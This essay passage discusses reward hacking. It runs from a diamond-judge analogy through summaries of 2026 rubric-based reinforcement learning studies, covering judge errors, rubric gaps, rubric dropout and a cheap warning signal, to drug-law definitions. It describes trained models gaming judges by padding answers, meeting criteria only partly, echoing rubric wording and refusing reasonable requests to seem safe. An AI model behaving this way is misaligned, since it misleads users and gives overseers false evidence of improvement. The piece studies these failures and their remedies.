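The usual reply is that a judge can know a concept and still judge wrongly when something is searching for its mistakes. A jeweller who is very good at recognising diamonds may still be fooled by a forger who can show her thousands of fakes, keep the ones that fool her and improve on them. It seems easy to build an agent that makes more diamonds in familiar settings, but one that makes as many as possible may show the judge objects unlike anything in the text the judge learned from. If the judge makes a consistent mistake, such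 as overrating stones under bright light, the agent may learn that mistake more easily than the concept of diamond.

### Adding up the expectations

Linked expectations protect the designer only if the penalty for failing one is large enough. For example, a judge might check seven expectations and give a point for each one met.

| Expectation | Gem diamond | Black industrial diamond | Cut glass |
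|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches sapphire | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Consists of carbon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has diamond's crystal structure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is transparent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is colourless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparkles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has polished facets | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Gem diamond gets the highest score per piece, but an agent with a budget also considers the cost. If it can make ten pieces of glass for the price of one gem, the glass scores 40 in total and the gem scores 7. A judge could prevent this by giving no points to anything that isn't carbon. She could also require all seven expectations to be met, which would exclude black diamonds but let in very few imitations.

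We can't work out a maximiser's chance of passing all seven tests by multiplying the chances for a random imitation, because a maximiser doesn't choose imitations at random and the tests may not be independent. If a random imitation had a one in ten chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all seven only once in ten million tries. But if the judge sees only a photograph, one convincing picture of a diamond can pass them all.

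### Rubrics

Companies that train language models now use checklists of this kind on questions that have no single right answer. For each question, somebody (or another model) writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. A language model then acts as the judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If every weight is positive, the score is:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

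Here w is a criterion's weight, g is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not, and d is the number of criteria. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weighted sum is exact, but all its inputs depend on how a model interprets ordinary language.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a score can mislead. The judge may mark a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it, which corresponds to model error in a physical simulation. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric may leave out something important, which leads to over-inclusion.

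Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, graded the answers in one training run, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in another. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade answers, but only to evaluate the training. The panel can make mistakes, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

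### Mistakes by the judge

To measure how much of the improvement was false, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. This estimate is cautious because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it.

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly accepted before training, as a share of all judgements | Newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected during training |
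|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The second-to-last column covers every judgement, while the last covers only new acceptances. Despite this difference, the weak judge's record on ordinary answers poorly predicted how it would perform under training. On medical questions, it wrongly accepted about one criterion in ten at the start, but by the end about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was false. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced the same pattern.

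The harm also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required warnings. In about 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required point.

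The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in checking rubrics and not in one model's blind spots. That may be right, but they sorted the mistakes using descriptions GPT-5.4 wrote, which could have made the two judges look more alike than they were.

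Few of these mistakes came from obscure language. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part. Any current language model can explain what that means, but the judge still accepted partial answers thousands of times. This supports the reply about the jeweller, since the judge had the concept but applied it badly to answers that training had selected for its approval.

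### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original, untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
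|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics seem to have caused this by rewarding what an answer contained. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or something was absent. An answer could therefore get about 90% of the available score while failing every criterion of the second kind.

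During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and they ran each configuration only once. But the result fits Russell's observation about unconstrained variables, since the rubrics barely penalised length.

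A rubric can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way in which an answer might mislead. A designer who defines a goal as a count of diamonds has the same difficulty with physical conditions. The rubric also lost some of the linked expectations that made the informal idea of "a good answer" useful, because it split that idea into separate clauses.

Overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26, and in science by 0.31 rather than 1.65. Even in the best of the four runs, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.6% of the time.

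The judges without a list noticed the decline, but this doesn't show that designers should drop the rubric and train on overall judgement, because no model had been trained to please those judges. If their overall ratings became the score, the agent would start searching for mistakes in them. The smile recogniser also judged without a list of clauses, and Yudkowsky expected it to fail too.

### Satisfying the words

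In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call this kind of failure "linguistic reward hacking", in which a model exploits gaps in the meaning of a criterion so that its answers satisfy the literal wording but not the intention. This is close to edge instantiation, but it also covers answers that are poor without being extreme.

Shan and Shao describe three forms of it. A model can write long answers with little substance because the rubric rewards completeness. It can sacrifice one quality for another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to seem safe. Or it can repeat the rubric's own words, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing anything to ensure it. Shan and Shao present this scheme as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. The long medical answers fit the first form well.

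They blame ambiguous and incomplete wording. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, they cite research in which automatic ratings agreed only moderately with human consensus (Kendall's τ of 0.3 to 0.4). Kendall's τ measures how often two rankings put pairs of items in the same order. Without ties, a value of 0.35 means they agree on about two pairs in three. "Diamond" is far less ambiguous than "helpful", so a judge of diamonds should begin with fewer errors, and the rubric results may overstate how badly an informal definition of diamond would do.

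Some systems rewrite their criteria during training. Shan and Shao report that in one of these, EvoLM, the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became a statement of the correct answer to a particular problem. The wording became more exact as the model improved, until checking a response against it took hardly any judgement. A criterion can be made this exact for a sum with a known answer, and to a large extent for diamond, but not for a question about how to comfort a patient.

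### Changing which criteria count

If a model learns to exploit fixed criteria, a designer could try changing them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured how serious this exploitation was. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded each model's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

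In the medical run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Two judges may score the same answers differently because one is harsher, not because the model is exploiting the other, so Yang and colleagues relied on whether each judge's scores rose or fell. If the stronger judge always marked answers ten points too low, its scores would still rise as the answers improved, so a constant bias can't make an improvement look like a decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that grew as the answers changed could produce the same pattern. However, the model's answers also became more uniform and formulaic, which fits exploitation better.

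Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organised" each time, whatever the content. If that criterion counts only half the time, the trick earns reward less reliably. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and all 16 are scored on the same criteria so that they can be compared fairly. The table gives the stronger judge's average score for the largest model over steps 400 to 600.

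| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The method requires few resources and it helped, but it mostly slowed the decline. In science, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing. For the smallest model, ignoring half the medical criteria brought no improvement. Yang and colleagues offer the comparison with a less reliable reward as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

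Many rubrics contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward tidy structure and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and leaving out the whole group, which improved the stronger judge's scores further. Neither version can add criteria missing from the rubric.

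### Scores from programs and scores from judges

To compare exact and informal scoring cleanly, experimenters would train the same model twice on the same task, with a program scoring one run and a judge scoring the other. They would then evaluate both runs with a measure that neither had used. The rubric experiments don't make this comparison, because a language model applied the criteria in every run.

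*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which a program calculates the reward by running a test or comparing an answer with the correct one. Here too, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps in one run while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward that combines several goals, Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness, which is similar to having the judge give no points to anything that isn't carbon.

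The tasks, models and measures in these works differ too much to show whether programs or judges are easier to exploit. The works do suggest that a judge's mistakes can be harder to notice. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or very near the end, so watching it would not have shown when to stop. To find the problem, they had three leading models each regrade every criterion. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

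A person can see that something is wrong with a solar panel hanging in mid-air, but may need medical training to notice that a long, fluent medical answer is missing a warning. This difference comes partly from the subject, not only from how the goal is defined. A physical design can also hide a fault, and an informal judge of diamonds might accept objects that look absurd.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign that needs no second judge. The trained model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view. The researchers then compare how likely the model would be to write the same words with and without the rubric:

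Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

The averages are per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. At first Δ is well below zero, because the model would seldom write such answers unprompted. It moves toward zero as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, Δ levelled off or reversed partway through training, even though the judge's score was still rising. But Δ compares the model only with the rubric, so it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

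### Drug laws

Drug law offers a rough comparison of exact and informal definitions, because legislators have tried both against people with a strong motive to get around them. Many laws control drugs by listing particular molecules or families of molecules. Chemists can easily check a substance against the list, but sellers can use the same list to find substances that aren't on it. When a government bans one compound, makers often switch to a related one with a similar effect. In 2014 and 2015, the European Union's drug monitoring agency recorded around 100 previously unseen drugs a year.

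The United States added an informal definition of banned drugs in 1986. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, courts can treat a substance as banned if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a banned drug's. Most courts also require a similar effect, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended one. So a seller can't escape the law by changing a molecule slightly. But the Act applies only to substances meant for human consumption, so sellers printed "not for human consumption" on packets of "bath salts" that they expected customers to swallow or snort.

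Defendants have repeatedly argued that "substantially similar" is too vague. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado ruled that it was too vague for one drug, because chemists disagreed about whether the drug was similar and had no accepted method of deciding. Appeal courts have mostly rejected such challenges since. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court reasoned that this requirement eases the concern about vagueness.

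The United Kingdom went further and defined drugs by their effects. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition alone would be far too broad, since it covers coffee and wine, so the Act lists exemptions, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines.

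The definition also has borderline cases. In 2016 the government's scientific advisers concluded that poppers, a group of inhaled drugs, fell outside the Act because they widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later, the Court of Appeal ruled that indirect effects count, which put the status of poppers back in doubt. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, failed in 2017 on the argument that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for recreation weren't medicines. In 2023 the government switched to an exact definition for nitrous oxide by adding it to its list of controlled drugs.

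The Home Office's November 2018 review of the Act found that the open sale of these drugs had largely ended and that use had fallen among adults in general. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners, and new substances were still appearing. The fall in use can't be attributed entirely to the informal definition, because the government had also added a large family of synthetic cannabinoids to its list of controlled drugs in December 2016.

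Part of this applies directly to a maximising machine. An exact list shows where the boundary lies, so someone looking for a loophole can safely work just outside it. A broader term covers substances that its drafters had never heard of. Both countries also combined definitions by effect, definitions by structure and exemptions, and each limited the mistakes that the others would cause.

The deterrent effect of an uncertain legal boundary may not carry over to an optimiser. Suppose a shopkeeper would earn £50,000 from selling a product that may be illegal if he weren't convicted, and would lose the equivalent of £1 million if he were. He should refuse to sell it if the chance of conviction is above 50,000/1,050,000, or about 5%. Vague wording can easily create that much doubt, and he can't reduce it by testing the law repeatedly.

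A model in training gets that kind of practice. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent. If the model writes 16 bad answers to a question, the judge has about a 15% chance of accepting at least one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. The designer could copy the law by making the penalty for a rejection 20 times the reward for an acceptance. The model would then gain, on average, only from answers with more than a 95% chance of acceptance. That would discourage answers the judge might well reject, but not bad answers that the model had already learned the judge would accept.

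The main legal objection to vague wording matters less for machines. Courts object to vague criminal laws because people deserve fair warning of which acts could send them to prison, and because police and prosecutors might enforce such laws arbitrarily. A diamond maximiser has no comparable claim to fair warning, so its designer could give it a standard that a court would strike down as too vague, as long as whoever applied the standard kept making the right decision.
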